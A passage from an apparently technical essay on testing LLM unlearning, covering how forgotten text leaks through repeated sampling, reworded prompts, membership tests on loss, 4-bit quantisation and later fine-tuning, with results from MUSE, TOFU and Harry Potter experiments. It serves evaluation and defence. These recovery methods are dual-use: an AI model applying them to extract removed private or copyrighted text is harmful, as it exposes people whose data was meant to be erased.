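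One of their examples has the same problem. A news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model's greedy answer was a disclaimer about external websites, but the worst of 64 samples contained 669, as did the worst of 64 from the retrained model.

Leakage depended more on top-p than on temperature. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. At a top-p of 0.2, sampling more answers to the TOFU questions revealed almost nothing new, because the cutoff excluded the suppressed tokens. A provider could therefore reduce leaks by fixing a low top-p, but only while it controls the sampling.

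Finding no leaks in a sample of answers is weak evidence that a given prompt won't leak the text. If none of 200 answers leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would give an 85% chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts. For exact text, computing its probability p directly takes less compute and is far more precise.

### Other prefixes and other words

The next step is to change the prompt. For exact text, the tester can shorten the prefix, remove it, put unrelated text before it, or ask for the passage by title. The tester computes p again for each prompt, and the target should apply to the highest value.

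A near-copy can be as harmful as an exact copy. Hayes and colleagues extend their definition to any output within a set edit distance of the original. There are usually too many such outputs to add up their probabilities, so this check again requires sampling.

*Cascade* (2026) provides a protocol for testing whether content can still come out, using the 400 TOFU questions in the 10% forget set. It tests each fact with 11 prompts: the original question, a paraphrase, and three versions each of an indirect question, a question with a partial clue, and an explicit request for the information. This produces 4,400 answers per model. The published score is the plain average of the five categories, which can hide a failure in one of them, so a tester should also report the worst category. Yüce and colleagues add prompts that prime the model with related context, and use the same judge instructions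 throughout so that the scores are comparable.

The scoring method has to match the complaint. Word overlap works well when the complaint is that the model recites text, but badly when it concerns facts in long answers, because a TOFU answer can repeat most of the reference sentence and still get the one sensitive detail wrong. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that such answers got high overlap scores, while a judge correctly gave them zero.

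Facts can also come out through reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests questions that combine several facts, and finds that forgotten knowledge is sometimes easier to recover this way than through a direct question. Language models built much of the benchmark and graded the answers, which may have introduced errors. The benchmark also doesn't cover questions that make the model reason in another language. Each new kind of prompt checks one more way a fact could come out, but no finite list of prompts can establish that the fact is gone.

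### Too improbable to be innocent

If a model retrained without the forbidden text exists, the tester should check whether the unlearned model's loss on that text is lower or higher than the retrained model's. A lower loss suggests that unlearning stopped too early, while a much higher loss can reveal that the text was removed. For example, if a model gives unfamiliar novels a loss of about 2 nats per token but gives one novel a loss of 10, anyone who can measure the loss on a list of candidate books can identify the one that someone tried to remove.

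The privacy leakage score in MUSE detects both errors. It is the relative difference between the unlearned and retrained models' AUCs on a membership test. The AUC here is the chance that a random forget text looks less familiar to the model than a random text it never saw. On the news articles, Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.47 for the retrained model, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored +108.1%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Gradient ascent with a KL term scored −96.1%, or an AUC of about 0.02. The articles look less familiar than unseen text to the first model and more familiar to the second, so with either model an outsider can tell forget texts from unseen ones in about 98% of pairs.

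Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found the same effect without a retrained model. They compared the loss on each text with the loss on near-copies in which another model had replaced some words. A large gap in either direction marks the text as unusual. After gradient ascent on 128 emails, this test was 50% more successful. They used dialogues from another dataset as comparison texts, but the dialogues were the same before and after unlearning, so the difference in genre is unlikely to explain the increase.

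Unlearning can also leave traces elsewhere in a model's behaviour. *Seamless Deception* (2026) describes earlier work in which trained classifiers recognised models after gradient-based unlearning, though the models' loss of fluency may have made this easy.

Keeping the chance of a leak to 1% over a million attempts requires a loss of only 0.37 nats per token on a 50-token passage, far below the loss on ordinary prose. Raising the loss above that of unfamiliar text therefore only makes the removal easier to detect.

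If there is no retrained model to compare against, unseen text of the same kind and period can serve as the baseline instead, but differences in style or subject will bias the comparison. Radić and colleagues proved that the original model and the forget set don't always determine the right answer.

### After rounding the weights

Providers often quantise a model before release, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. With N bits, a common scheme rounds every weight w in a block to a multiple of a step Δ:

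$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 at 4 bits and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they remain different. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that when this loss affects a large share of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is practically the same as the rounded original.

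Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first showed how serious this can be. Across methods with a term to protect utility, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. These are their results on the Harry Potter books:

| | Verbatim, full precision → 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision → 4 bits |
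|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 13.0 → 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 → 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Preference loss with a retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

In the third row, rounding brought back most of the novels and repaired much of the damage to retained knowledge, as one would expect if rounding had undone the unlearning.

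Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a similar pattern on MUSE News, where the knowledge kept rose from about 13% to 54%. Many of their baseline scores match the 2024 scores to the decimal, so this is probably not an independent measurement. They add the explanation that the forget loss changes much more sharply than the retain loss around the unlearned weights, so the small shifts from rounding undo forgetting before they harm anything else.

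They therefore simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For the preference loss with a KL term, this lowered forget-set knowledge after 4-bit rounding from 53.7 to 29.3, but retained knowledge also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6.

Other 2026 results show that forgetting can survive rounding. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured verbatim scores after 4-bit rounding of 5.79 on News (up 4.69 points) and 0.87 on Books (almost unchanged). *KUDA* (2026) reports forgetting that largely survives both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of utility at 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) concentrates the update in a small part of the network. Confining an update of a given total length to 1% of the weights makes each change ten times as large on average, so more of the changes survive rounding.

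Developers should repeat every earlier check on the exact files that users will receive. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that later fine-tuning can also restore forgotten text, even when the new training data are harmless. Passing the checks therefore doesn't guarantee that versions other people train from the model will pass them too.

### Which failures the formulation can fix

| Failure | Would a lower p help? | Would a tighter tolerance help? |
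|---|---|---|
| One text still comes out | Yes, with a threshold for each text | No |
| The text leaks after many tries | Yes | No |
| Another prefix brings it out | Yes, if training includes such prefixes | No |
| The facts come out in other words | Only if training includes the rewordings | No |
| The text is suspiciously improbable | No, it makes this worse | Only by limiting how far training goes |
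| Rounding restores the text | Not reliably | No, and it may make this worse |
| Other abilities suffer | No | Yes, for text like the retain set |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that preserving utility conflicts with making unlearning survive quantisation, because methods preserve utility by keeping weight changes small, and quantisation can round small changes away. A retain ceiling limits the loss on retained data rather than how far the weights move, so it allows large changes in directions that barely affect that data. Small learning rates may still prevent training from making such large changes.

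The constrained problem could account for quantisation by computing both the forget term and the retain loss on the rounded weights. It could also address over-forgetting by giving each text an acceptable range of loss, with the upper limit taken from unseen text. Choi and colleagues already train for small changes in the weights, but they caution that this alone doesn't protect against different prompts or attempts at recovery.

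The formulation doesn't directly constrain the information that remains inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that existing methods suppress the output but leave the underlying knowledge in the hidden states, the model's internal representations of the text. The paper proposes training against a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the knowledge from those states. A successful probe doesn't prove that a prompt could make the model produce the passage. But generation probability depends only on the final output, so a model can meet every target for p even when a probe can still read the knowledge from its hidden states.
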